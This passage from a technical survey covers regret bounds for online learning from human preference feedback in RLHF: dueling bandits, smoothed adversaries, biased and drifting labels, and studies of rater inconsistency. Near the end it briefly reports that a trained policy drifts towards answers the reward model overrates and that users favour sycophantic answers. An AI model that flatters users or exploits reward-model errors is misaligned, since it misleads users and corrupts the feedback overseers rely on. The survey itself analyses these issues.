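To see this, let δ = f − Ŷ. The left side is the predicted lead of i plus Σ_b p(b) δ[i, b]. The system shows i first and b second with probability p(i)p(b), so the squared errors on the right include (γ/4) · p(i) p(b) δ[i, b]² for each b. Since δ − (γ/4) p(i) δ² is at most 1/(γ p(i)), the errors contribute at most 1/(γ p(i)) once we subtract these squared terms from the left side. Step 2 allows for twice that.

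It remains to show that suitable probabilities exist. Think of step 2 as a game in which the system picks p and an opponent picks i from a distribution q. The minimax theorem lets the opponent announce q first, and the system can then copy it. With p = q, the average predicted lead is zero, because both answers come from the same distribution, and the second term averages Σ_i q(i) · 2/(γ q(i)) = 2K/γ. To keep all probabilities positive, the proof mixes in a small uniform share, which raises the total to 5K/γ and requires γ ≥ 2K. (Letting this share shrink to zero gives 2K/γ for every γ, so the requirement is an artefact of the proof.)

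For example, suppose there are two answers, γ = 100, and the prediction is that A beats B 70% of the time, which makes the entry 0.4. With 2K/γ on the right side of step 2, A gets probability 0.952 and B gets 0.048, so the system shows A twice in 91% of rounds. Comparing A with itself gives no information, so a system with low regret collects few useful comparisons.

### The regret bound and its dependence on K

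If the oracle's squared-loss regret is at most R, the squared errors total at most R in expectation. Summing the inequality over T rounds and setting γ = √(20KT/R) gives

best-response regret ≤ √(5KTR) for T ≥ 4KR.

The condition on T ensures that γ is at least 2K. Saha and Krishnamurthy draw the prompts from a fixed distribution, but the inequality holds for every prompt, so the argument also covers adversarial prompts when the oracle is online.

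Because the entries span twice the range of the earlier ratings, exponential weights over N functions now gives R = 8 ln N. With 1,000 functions, four answers and a million rounds, the regret is at most 0.033 per round, so even the best opponent would win at most 51.7% of the time on average.

Leaving out constants, the bound depends on the class as follows:

| Class | Oracle regret R | Best-response regret |
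|---|---|---|
| N functions | ln N | √(KT ln N) |
| linear, d features, Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth | d ln(T/d) | √(dKT ln(T/d)) |
| linear, gradient descent | √T | √K · T^(3/4) |
| one prompt, any preference matrix | K², up to logarithms | √(K³T), up to logarithms |

The regret in the last row is a factor of K worse than the optimal √(KT). With one prompt and sixteen answers, the oracle has to learn 120 entries, although most of them compare two poor answers. *Sparring* achieves the optimal rate by running two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, one to choose each answer in the pair, and rewarding each copy when its answer wins. Saha and Krishnamurthy also describe an optimistic algorithm from the theory of multi-player games. Its regret is of order K√T, up to logarithms, which lies between the other two.

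### What a Bradley-Terry reward adds

Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising an answer's reward raises its chance of beating each other answer. The answer with the highest reward is therefore the opponent's best choice whatever the system does, so the system needs to randomize only to explore. Each matrix is also determined by K rewards instead of K(K − 1)/2 free entries. For a single prompt, this lowers R from order K² to order K, and MinMaxDB's regret from √(K³T) to K√T, up to logarithms.

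The dependence on T does not improve. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves that regret of order √(KT) is unavoidable even if preferences are transitive (A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C).

For linear rewards, regret can depend only weakly on K, the number of candidate answers. In *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gopalan (2020) prove a regret bound of order √(dT ln K), up to other logarithmic factors, and a lower bound of order √(dT). With sixteen answers, √K is 4 and √(ln K) is about 1.7. However, their proof requires the sets of candidate answers to be drawn independently from one distribution.

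A reward also makes the probabilities easier to compute. Sekhari and colleagues show that if the oracle predicts a reward for each answer, the system can draw both answers with SquareCB's inverse gap weights. An error that is the same for all K answers changes neither the weights nor the comparisons, so we can subtract the average error under p. The expected squared error of a single reward is then half that of the difference between two independent draws. If R′ bounds the total squared error in reward differences, SquareCB's bound √(2KTR) holds with R = R′/2, and

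expected action regret ≤ √(KTR′),

where action regret now means the best answer's reward minus the average reward of the two shown.

With a log-loss oracle, R′ is at most 2/s times the log-loss regret, where s is the smallest slope of the logistic function, so the exponential factor returns. If the largest reward difference grows from 1 to 10 and the log-loss regret stays the same, the bound on action regret grows 66-fold.

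Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, remove this factor from the leading term of the regret for any realizable class of bounded rewards. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, fits a reward function r₁ to all past comparisons by log loss and chooses the answer a with the highest r₁. It then considers all reward functions whose past log loss is close to that of r₁, and picks the function r₂ and the second answer b that maximize

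2r₂(b) − r₁(b) − 2r₂(a).

If the true reward r* is among these functions, r* together with the best answer a* cannot score higher than r₂ with b. Since r₁(a*) is at most r₁(a), rearranging gives

2r*(a*) − r*(a) − r*(b) ≤ |error of r₁ on r(a) − r(b)| + 2 · |error of r₂ on r(a) − r(b)|.

The regret thus depends only on errors about the pair the rater compares. The number of rounds with large errors can be exponential in the reward range, but it grows only logarithmically with T. For the other rounds, the bound is polynomial in the range. SI-CDB must search all plausible reward functions in every round, so it is not a reduction to an online oracle, and its regret depends on a version of the eluder dimension.

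### When no preference function in the class is correct

Without realizability, no algorithm can guarantee best-response regret that grows more slowly than T. A weaker target is *policy regret*, for which the opponent must follow one of N given policies throughout the stream. Sparring two copies of Exp4, a bandit algorithm that keeps a weight for every policy, achieves the optimal order √(KT ln N), but it is too slow to run when N is large. Miroslav Dudík and colleagues, who introduced contextual dueling bandits in 2015, also gave an efficient algorithm that uses an optimization oracle to find the best policy on stored data. Its regret is of order T^(2/3).

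Saha and Krishnamurthy explain why the efficient √T algorithms for ordinary bandits do not carry over to comparisons. Those algorithms estimate the regret of every policy to within order 1/√t after t rounds. Suppose A always beats B, A ties with C, and B leads C by a small amount ε. The regret of always showing C is then ε, and the system can measure it only by comparing B with C. Each such duel adds ½ to the regret, since an opponent could have played A. Distinguishing ε = c/√T from ε = 8c/√T, for a constant c, takes a number of duels proportional to T, so the regret is proportional to T. This rules out one method of proof, and Saha and Krishnamurthy leave open whether another efficient algorithm exists.

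In *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, Saha and Schapire (2025) replace the online oracle with an offline one. Up to logarithmic factors, they obtain best-response regret of order K√T for K actions and √(dT) for continuous action spaces. Offline oracles are easier to build, and *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) points out that statistical learning theory offers more guarantees for them. But Saha and Schapire's oracle predicts preferences, so their result does not solve the open problem, which concerns an oracle that searches over policies.

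For ordinary bandits with such a policy oracle, *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) achieves regret of order √(KT ln(2N)) · ln(2KT) with arbitrary losses. Earlier efficient algorithms had regret of order T^(2/3). The new algorithm adds random noise to the policies' scores, and its proof does not need accurate regret estimates for every policy, so the example with A, B and C does not rule out a similar method for duels. However, the theorem requires independent prompts and losses fixed before play. It would not apply if two copies of the algorithm sparred, because each copy's losses would depend on the other's past choices.

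### Asking for fewer comparisons

Human comparisons are expensive, so a system should request one only if the result could change its choice. Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm, AURORA, makes this decision with an online regression oracle, for adversarial prompts and transitive preferences:

1. Keep every function in F whose squared differences from the oracle's predictions, summed over past queries, are at most a threshold β.
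2. List the best answer to the current prompt under each of these functions.
3. If the list contains one answer, show it without a query.
4. Otherwise, choose two answers from the list and ask the rater.

The threshold is on the order of the oracle's regret plus a logarithmic term, so the true function stays in the set with high probability. In step 4, AURORA draws uniformly from the list until its estimate of the accumulated regret reaches √(KT/β), then switches to probabilities like MinMaxDB's.

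Suppose the best answer leads every other by at least Δ for every prompt, and let E be the eluder dimension of F at scale Δ. Up to logarithms, with high probability,

- the regret is at most the smaller of √(KTβ) and K²β²E/Δ;
- the number of queries is at most the smaller of T and K³β³E²/Δ².

The second expression in each line does not grow with T, apart from logarithms. Whenever the list contains two answers, some remaining functions must disagree by at least Δ on a pair, and the eluder dimension limits how often this can happen.

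The query bound guarantees a saving only after a very large number of rounds. With K = 4, β = 10, E = 20 and Δ = 0.2, the bound is 640 million queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that when Δ = √(K/T), any algorithm with worst-case regret of order √(KT) needs on the order of T queries on some instance, so there it can reduce queries by at most a constant factor.

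*AERO* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models with a limited budget of comparisons. It trains several reward models separately and uses their disagreement to decide which comparisons to send to the rater. Disagreement between a few networks is much easier to compute than the set of all plausible functions, but the true reward function is not guaranteed to be among those networks.

### Training language models on comparisons

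The reduction applies directly when a language model proposes sixteen answers per prompt and a reward model updates only its last layer. Suppose the features have length at most 1 and the weights length at most ½, so that reward differences are at most 1. Gradient descent then has log-loss regret of at most 1,000 nats after a million comparisons. This makes R′ about 10,200 and the action regret at most 0.40 per round. After 100 million comparisons, the bound is 0.13. The guarantee assumes that some setting of the last layer gives the true reward.

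In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) train all layers by log loss and choose the first answer greedily and the second optimistically. For rewards between −1 and 1, their regret bound is of order D√T/s, up to logarithms, where the *effective dimension* D measures how many directions in feature space the comparisons cover. The bound is useful only if D grows more slowly than √T. It also requires the network's width to grow polynomially with T, so the features again stay close to their random starting values.

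DEPO, the exploration method of Zhang and colleagues, trains the language model directly. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) as the reward of answer a and fits the policy π to comparisons by log loss. DEPO refits the policy to all past comparisons and adds a bonus for answers whose features are poorly covered by those comparisons. The second answer in each duel comes from an older copy of the policy, which the algorithm replaces at fixed intervals.

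DEPO's regret bound uses confidence intervals instead of an online oracle. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a finite class of candidate rewards and a true reward that is linear in known features. The expected comparison in every round must also provide at least a fixed amount of information about every direction in feature space. This diversity condition is strong because it presupposes much of the coverage that exploration is supposed to produce. It also becomes harder to satisfy as training proceeds, since the policy and its older copy write increasingly similar answers.

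## What is gained if the stream is less than fully adversarial?

Bisecting thresholds requires an adversary that can place each input exactly, which a language model that samples its answers at random cannot do. Several intermediate models of the stream therefore restrict the inputs and leave the labels arbitrary, while others restrict the labels.

### Smoothed adversaries

A *smoothed adversary* draws each input x_t from a distribution p_t that it chooses. The distribution may depend on the whole past, but its density relative to a fixed base distribution μ is at most 1/σ. An event with probability q under μ therefore has probability at most q/σ under p_t. With σ = 1, the inputs are independent draws from μ, and as σ approaches 0, the setting approaches the fully adversarial one. If μ is uniform on [0, 1] and σ = 0.01, the adversary can confine an input to an interval of length 0.01, but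 not to a shorter one.

This restriction makes thresholds learnable. The learner can divide [0, 1] into N equal cells and run exponential weights on the thresholds at the cell boundaries. Rounding a threshold θ to a boundary of its cell changes predictions only for inputs in that cell. Two given inputs share a cell with probability at most 1/(σN). For T = 10,000, σ = 0.01 and N = 10¹⁴, the chance that any of the 50 million pairs shares a cell is at most 0.00005. If no pair does, rounding adds at most one error, so the regret is at most about √(½ T ln N) + 2, or 403, compared with 5,000 against an unrestricted adversary. Lowering σ to one millionth requires N = 10¹⁸ and raises the bound only to 457.

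Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty proved that regret of order √(dT ln(T/σ)) is achievable for every binary class of VC dimension d, and that order √(dT ln(1/σ)) is unavoidable in general. Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, extend the upper bound to real-valued functions. With fat_δ now denoting the ordinary fat-shattering dimension, and for a convex L-Lipschitz loss, the minimax regret is at most of order

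L · (ln T)^(3/2) · ln(T/σ) · inf over α of { αT + √T ∫_α^2 √(fat_{cδ}) dδ },

where c is a constant. If fat_δ grows like δ^(−p), the regret grows like √T for p < 2 and like T^(1−1/p) for p > 2, up to logarithms, as it does for independent data. The logarithms are large, however. At a million rounds they multiply √T by about 700 even for σ = 1, so the theorem describes the growth of the regret much better than its size.

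The proof uses a *coupling*, which generates the adversary's inputs from independent draws:

1. In each round, draw k candidate inputs independently from μ.
2. Accept a candidate z with probability σ times the density of p_t relative to μ at z. This product is at most 1.
3. Use the first accepted candidate as x_t.

Each candidate is accepted with probability σ, and an accepted candidate has distribution p_t. All k candidates are rejected with probability (1 − σ)^k ≤ exp(−σk). With σ = 0.01, T = 10,000 and k = 1,382, the chance that this happens in at least one round is at most 1%. So with probability at least 99%, the whole stream lies in a pool of 13.8 million independent draws, even though the adversary reacts to the full history.

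On a finite pool, the sequential dimension cannot greatly exceed the ordinary one. A binary class of VC dimension d has at most (eM/d)^d different labellings of M inputs, by the Sauer-Shelah lemma. A shattered tree of depth D requires 2^D labellings, so the Littlestone dimension is at most d · log₂(eM/d). For thresholds on the pool of 13.8 million inputs, the Littlestone dimension is 23 instead of infinite. Block and colleagues use a similar inequality for real-valued functions, with a factor logarithmic in the size of the pool.

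### Efficient learners pay more

The proof of this bound constructs no algorithm. For practical methods, Block and colleagues assume a training procedure that finds the function in F with the smallest total loss on any dataset. (The losses may carry positive or negative weights.) They give two learners for real-valued classes with p < 2:

- The improper learner simulates the remaining rounds with random signs and inputs drawn from μ. Its regret is of order √(T/σ), up to logarithms, and it calls the training procedure about √T · ln T times per round.
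- The proper learner adds random noise to the past losses and trains once per round. Its regret is of order T^(2/3)/σ^(1/3), again up to logarithms.

The regret of both learners grows with a power of 1/σ instead of with log(1/σ). Some dependence on a power of 1/σ is unavoidable for proper learners that use this kind of training procedure, because they need total computing time of at least order 1/√σ. Whether efficient improper learners can do better is an open question.

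A small Rademacher complexity under μ also does not guarantee small regret. Suppose μ puts nearly all its weight on one input at which all functions in F agree. A typical sample from μ consists mostly of copies of this input, but a smoothed adversary can avoid it altogether. Block and colleagues use such a distribution to prove that any regret bound based on ordinary Rademacher complexity under μ must include a power of 1/σ.

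### When the base distribution is unknown

All these learners need samples from μ. Without them, a smoothed adversary can be as harmful as an unrestricted one for the first 1/σ rounds. For thresholds, suppose the adversary tosses all its coins in advance. The tosses determine the T inputs of the bisection, so μ can be uniform on them. A point mass on any one of these inputs has density T relative to μ, which satisfies the smoothness condition if T ≤ 1/σ. The learner, who does not know μ, faces an ordinary bisection and has regret of T/2.

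If μ is one of n known candidates, the learner can run one copy of its algorithm for each candidate and combine the copies with exponential weights, which adds regret of order √(T ln n).

Liu and Roy study how much not knowing μ increases regret under log loss on longer streams, assuming that the labels are realizable in the mean. If the ordinary dimension at scale ε is at most d ln(1/ε), their learner has regret of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithms. They also construct a class for which every learner's regret is at least of order √(dT(1 − σ)/σ), or of order T if that is smaller. When μ is known, earlier work by Bhatt, Haghtalab and Shetty achieves regret of order d, up to logarithms, even with arbitrary labels. For d = 20, σ = 0.01 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bounds are about 45,000 nats when μ is unknown and 20 nats when it is known.

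The square root arises because the learner must substitute past inputs for μ. Let e_t be the round-t model's average squared error on earlier inputs, measured on the square roots of the probabilities. The proof essentially bounds the total squared error on new inputs by order √((T/σ) · Σ_t e_t). A model fitted to t labels has e_t of about d/t, so the sum is about d ln T and the bound is √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors.

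### Language models as smoothed adversaries

In online RLHF, regularization limits how far the policy can move from the initial model. The following bound is a derivation from the definition of σ and the formula for the regularized policy, not a theorem from the papers on smoothed learning. (Wu, Yang and colleagues use the same limit on the policy in their analysis of greedy sampling.)

Suppose the prompts are independent draws from one distribution, and the policy is the regularized optimum, proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β). If r lies in [0, R], the exponential is at most exp(R/β), and the normalizing factor, its average under the initial model π_ref, is at least 1. The policy therefore makes no answer more than exp(R/β) times as likely as the initial model does, and

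σ ≥ exp(−R/β).

Each sample from the base distribution μ is a prompt paired with the initial model's answer to it. A developer can generate these samples by running that model on stored prompts, so the lower bounds for an unknown μ do not apply.

For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the density ratio is at most about 22,000, and its logarithm is 10. In the upper bound for the best learner, the factor ln(T/σ) rises from 13.8 to 23.8 at a million rounds. Efficient learners fare much worse. For a class whose ordinary dimension grows more slowly than 1/α², their guarantees give the following regret per round after a million ratings, leaving out constants and logarithms:

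| Learner | Independent answers, σ = 1 | R = 1, β = 0.2 | R = 1, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Efficient, improper | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| Efficient, proper | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

If both answers in a comparison come independently from the policy, the limit on the density ratio is squared, so its logarithm doubles from 10 to 20. The logarithm stays at 10 if one answer comes from the initial model. Picking the best of n answers from the initial model gives a much smaller ratio. An event with probability q under that model occurs in at least one of n draws with probability at most nq, so σ is at least 1/n for any selection rule.

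The derivation describes the exact optimum of regularized training, but a network trained by gradient steps may put far more weight on some answers than that optimum does. A policy that always gives the same long answer has an enormous density ratio. Users who change their prompts in response to earlier answers also violate the assumption of independent prompts. Smoothing hardly slows the growth of regret for linear and Lipschitz reward functions anyway, because their sequential dimension is of about the same order as the ordinary one.

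### Inputs known or predicted in advance

If a developer collects ratings for a fixed set of stored answers, the learner can see all the inputs before the first rating arrives. This setting is called *transductive* online learning, and the labels are still arbitrary. Thresholds produce at most T + 1 different labellings of T known inputs, so exponential weights has regret of at most √(½ T ln(T + 1)), which is about 215 for T = 10,000.

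Raman, Xie and Zhou (2025), in *Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression*, prove that a class is learnable in this setting under absolute loss if and only if its ordinary fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. Their upper bound follows the symmetrization argument for sequential Rademacher complexity. Since the inputs are fixed before any coin toss, there is no input tree, and the regret is at most 2LT times the ordinary Rademacher complexity. For the lower bound, the coin-tossing adversary of the agnostic case uses a shattered list in place of a tree, which forces regret of at least

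sup over α of (α/4) · √(T · min(fat_α, T)).

Restricting the adversary can make functions of bounded variation learnable. Suppose the reward is a function of one feature in [0, 1], and the function's upward and downward movements add up to at most V. Jumps are allowed, so for V = 1 the class contains the thresholds, and an unrestricted adversary can force regret of T/2 over T rounds.

The ordinary dimension, however, is at most V/α + 1. If m inputs in increasing order are shattered, some function f in the class is alternately above and below the dividing values, and another function g has the opposite pattern. Between neighbouring inputs, the absolute changes in f and g add up to at least 2α, because the difference between the two dividing values cancels. One of them therefore has total variation of at least α(m − 1), which cannot exceed V. Raman and colleagues obtain a dimension of the same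 order by another route and deduce regret of order √(VT), up to logarithmic factors.

When the inputs are not known in advance, a predictor may still guess them. If the learner restarts a transductive algorithm after each wrong guess, M wrong guesses divide the rounds into M + 1 stretches, whose regret bounds add up to order √((M + 1)VT) for functions of bounded variation. For V = 1, M = 100 and a million rounds, this is about 0.01 per round, ignoring constants and logarithms. Raman and colleagues prove a general bound of this form. Their learner also never does much worse than the best guarantee for unrestricted inputs, however bad the predictor is. For Lipschitz functions, a guess within ε of the true input can count as correct, which adds a term proportional to εT to the regret bound.

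In online RLHF, a developer may know the prompts in advance, but the answers depend on future versions of the policy. The developer can rarely predict an answer word for word, so only the bound for approximate predictions could be useful, with each answer represented by a few features.

### Independent inputs with arbitrary labels

Wu, Heidari and colleagues (2022), in *Expected Worst Case Regret via Stochastic Sequential Covering*, study inputs drawn independently from one distribution that the learner does not know, with labels that an adversary may choose. A *stochastic sequential cover* is a set of experts whose predictions depend only on the inputs so far. With probability at least 1 − δ over the inputs, every function in F must be within α of some expert in all T rounds.

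Thresholds show why independence helps. One simple learner approves an input only if it is at least as large as the smallest input labelled as approved so far. For a fixed θ and exact labels, it errs in round t only if x_t is the smallest approved input among the first t. Every order of the inputs is equally likely, so this has probability at most 1/t. The expected number of errors in 10,000 rounds is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000, or about 9.8, whereas an adversary choosing inputs by bisection could force an error in every round. Experts with preset lists of corrections then form a cover, as in the agnostic argument of Ben-David and colleagues.

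For a class of VC dimension d, Wu and colleagues use a prediction rule that with high probability makes at most order d ln T errors for every function in the class at once. The cover then needs about exp(d ln² T) experts, so the regret under log loss is at most of order d ln² T. They also prove a lower bound of order d ln(T/d) for some class. If the ordinary dimension of a real-valued class grows like α^(−p), the regret under log loss is of order T^(p/(p+1)), up to logarithms, and this rate cannot be improved in general. The bound of Bilodeau and colleagues for adversarial inputs has the same form, but its p comes from the sequential entropy, which can be infinite when the ordinary dimension is small.

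Even with independent inputs, regret can depend on whether the benchmark is fixed before the stream or chosen in hindsight. In an example by Wu and colleagues, F contains all functions on [0, 1] that equal 1 at up to T inputs and 0 elsewhere. With uniform inputs, any function chosen in advance is 0 throughout the stream with probability 1, so always predicting 0 gives no regret against it. But if the labels are coin tosses, some function in F fits all of them in hindsight, and the regret is at least T/2.

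A related distinction appears in work on smoothed inputs with an unknown base distribution and arbitrary labels. Blanchard (2025) analysed "oblivious" regret, while *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2026) studies regret against a benchmark that adapts to the stream.

### Limits on false feedback

Other models leave the inputs unrestricted and limit how far the labels depart from a true reward function. The simplest limit caps the number of false labels at C. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) studies pairwise comparisons when an adversary may falsify a minority of them. For comparisons without prompts, an earlier algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues has the regret that is optimal when no labels are false, plus a term proportional to C.

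A finer measure is the total bias. Suppose the mean label in round t is f*(x_t) + b_t, and the absolute values of the b_t add up to at most ω. The expansion that turned squared-loss regret into estimation error now leaves an extra term 2b_t(ŷ_t − f*(x_t)), which is at most 2|b_t| for scores in [0, 1]. So

expected Σ_t (ŷ_t − f*(x_t))² ≤ expected regret + 2ω.

With 1,000 candidate functions and ω = 100, the bound on the total squared error rises from 13.8 to 213.8. If the developer knows ω and adjusts SquareCB for it, the bound on its expected action regret becomes √(2KT(R + 2ω)). With four actions and a million rounds, the regret bound rises from 0.011 to 0.041 per round.

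This bound grows like √(ωT), but using comparisons more carefully can reduce the regret from imperfect feedback to order ω. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M sources of feedback, such as raters or other reward models. In each round, every source compares the policy's output with that of a fixed reference policy. Each source's winning probabilities may differ from the true ones by a total of at most ω over T rounds. Regret is measured in terms of the probability of beating the reference.

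When a policy generates text, each token extends the answer, so the effect of every action is known. In this case, for rewards linear in d features, Shi and colleagues prove a bound of order d√(T/M) + dω, up to logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than order √(T/M) or less than order ω.

To prove the lower bound of order ω, suppose one answer beats the reference with probability ½ + ω/T and another with probability ½. Let every source toss a fair coin instead of judging. The total deviation is at most ω, but the labels contain no information about which answer is better. A learner therefore chooses the worse answer half the time on average, which gives regret of ω/2.

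Additional raters stop helping once ω reaches about √(T/M). For a million rounds and four raters, this threshold is 500, which is an average bias of 0.0005 per comparison. If the raters share a constant bias of 0.01, ω is 10,000, and the unavoidable regret is of order 0.01 per round however many raters there are.

Ignoring the bias can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which an optimistic algorithm that treats all labels as unbiased has regret of order ω√T. With ω = 100 and a million rounds, this is 100,000, whereas √T + ω is 1,100. The algorithm fits the bias as if it were part of the reward, and its confidence set, which allows only for random noise, can exclude the true function. Their own algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where the plausible reward functions still disagree strongly, so a few biased labels cannot determine the reward in a direction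 with little other data.

The weights require an upper limit on ω. Setting this limit to √(T/M) does not change the order of the regret, but the guarantee fails if the true ω exceeds the limit.

### Preferences that drift

A budget for false labels is a poor description of a lasting change in what raters want. Suppose a new guideline shifts winning probabilities by 0.1 halfway through a million comparisons. Relative to the old preferences, the total deviation is 50,000, but the reward function has changed only once. *Dynamic regret* therefore compares the learner with a sequence of functions f_1, …, f_T:

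Σ_t ℓ(ŷ_t, y_t) − Σ_t ℓ(f_t(x_t), y_t).

If the sequence could change freely, it might fit pure noise, so the bound must depend on how much it changes.

Suppose the sequence switches at most S times among N functions. There are at most N^(S+1) · (eT/S)^S such sequences, and exponential weights can treat each as an expert. Under squared loss with scores in [0, 1], this gives

dynamic regret ≤ 2(S + 1) ln N + 2S ln(eT/S).

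For 1,000 functions, ten switches and a million rounds, the bound is about 402, compared with 13.8 for a single fixed function. The learner can get nearly the same guarantee without listing the sequences. It keeps one weight per function and, after each round, redistributes a small fraction of the total weight equally among the functions, so a function that has long predicted badly can recover quickly when preferences change.

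For linear rewards, the natural measure of drift is the path length P, the total distance that the best weight vector u_t moves. The analysis of online gradient descent needs only one change. When u_t moves by a distance δ, the squared distance between the learner's weights and u_t increases by at most 4Dδ, because all weight vectors have length at most D. With the best step size, the result is

dynamic regret ≤ G · √(T(D² + 4DP)).

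With D = ½, G = 1 and a million rounds, the bound is 500 for P = 0 and 4,500 for P = 10, or 0.0045 per round.

No learner can improve on this upper bound by more than a constant factor. If n = 1 + P/(2D) is a whole number, the adversary can divide the stream into n equal periods and use the coin-tossing strategy with perpendicular inputs in each. The best weights move by at most 2D between periods, so their path length is at most P. The learner's regret is at least GD√(T/n) in each period and G√(T(D² + DP/2)) in total, which is at least about a third of the upper bound.

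The best step size depends on P. In the example with P = 10, it is nine times as large as for fixed preferences, so old ratings lose their influence sooner. A developer who does not know P can run several copies with different step sizes and combine them with exponential weights. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, combining ten copies adds at most about 1,070 to the regret over a million rounds.

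## Is an adversarial sequence the right model of human feedback?

In the worst-case model, a single opponent picks every input and every label. Real feedback has several sources. Users write the prompts, a language model writes the answers, raters supply the labels, and guidelines or personal taste set the standard for the labels. Each source may be independent of the past, adaptive (it reacts to earlier rounds), drifting (it changes over time for reasons unrelated to earlier rounds) or malicious (it tries to make the learner fail). The evidence supports a different assumption for each source.

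### Prompts and answers

Prompts drawn at random from a stored collection are independent, but live prompts are not. Each message in a conversation responds to the previous answer, and over months people find new uses for an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. OpenAI gives no figures, but the change looks like drift rather than an opponent's strategy.

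Training on the reward model's scores changes what the language model writes next, so the answers are adaptive by construction, even if every user and rater is honest.

Like an adversary, a policy trained in this way moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. But it is trained for high predicted reward, whereas the adversary in the lower-bound proofs chooses inputs on which the remaining candidate functions differ. Exploration rules such as AURORA's are closer to that adversary because they request a comparison only when plausible functions differ on the best answer, though they do so to speed up learning. Neither the policy nor the exploration rule controls the rater's judgement, so adaptive inputs do not justify assuming adversarial labels.

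### How reliable are the labels?

Exact realizability would require raters to give the same judgement whenever they see the same pair of answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten ChatGPT users compared the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They did so 74% of the time when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight.

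If we ignore ties, we would expect 68% agreement from a rater who picks one answer with probability 0.8 each time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a perfect model of such a rater has a log loss of 0.50 nats per comparison, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 1/2.

People also give similar items different scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of rated conversations, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%). One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the figure is 35.7%, but more than half of those observations come from prompts that differ in how harmful they are. Among prompts with equivalent meaning,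 29% of the paired ratings were more than 15 points apart.

This inconsistency does not behave like symmetric noise. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the 13-point difference may be a ceiling effect, because a rater who scores most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

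Different raters disagree even more often. Jha (2026) reanalysed 10,461 comparisons from the MultiPref dataset in *Whose Gold?*, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. The two experts gave different verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) on 50.1% of the items. The crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other on 2,885 items, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those.

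Averages are much more stable than single labels. Both of Jha's groups ranked the six language models in the same order, although he estimates that the two rankings would probably differ somewhere with ten models. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, random halves of the labels gave nearly the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97 (1 is perfect).

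An adversary's labels would not have to average out like this. The measurements fit a stable mean with a lot of noise around it, as in realizability in the mean. But the mean depends on who does the rating, and it may not correspond to any function in F.

Scalar ratings are especially sensitive to the choice of raters. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, raters' mean scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. A change of workforce could therefore move the average rating by up to about a third of the scale, even if the answers and everyone's taste stayed the same. Raters agreed more closely when they compared pairs, because a comparison cancels out a rater's tendency to score high or low.

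The risk of malicious labels depends mainly on who can submit them. A developer can identify paid raters and check their work, but a coordinated group can submit many insincere votes through an open rating button. There are few public measurements of how often this affects reward models, so the case for modelling it is that it could happen.

### Does the standard stay fixed?

There is little direct evidence on drift. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator scored the same images twice, six months apart. The weighted kappa between the two sets of scores was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Most changes were to a neighbouring score, and the paper attributes them to a change in the annotator's sensitivity to errors in the images. However, this was only one person, and without a repeat after a few days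 we cannot tell drift from ordinary inconsistency.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress under shared working conditions could change what raters reward, making them drift together. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but present no data. In their model, the effect averages out if raters' states vary independently around a stable norm. But if one state becomes more common for a long period, the mean label shifts, and collecting more labels does not correct it.

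Earlier answers can also change who gives feedback later. *Sycophantic* answers flatter users or endorse what they already believe. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants considered hypothetical conflicts with another person. They rated the quality of sycophantic answers 0.63 points higher and their own likelihood of returning to the AI 0.82 points higher. Their willingness to repair the relationship fell by 1.34 points. The study measured stated intentions rather than behaviour, but if people act on them, users who like agreement will supply a growing share of the ratings, and the mean label will shift even if no individual changes how they rate.

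A fixed standard is therefore a reasonable assumption for a few days of feedback but a doubtful one for a year. Changes in rating guidelines are the easiest kind of drift to handle, because the developer knows when they happen.

### Arguments for the worst-case model

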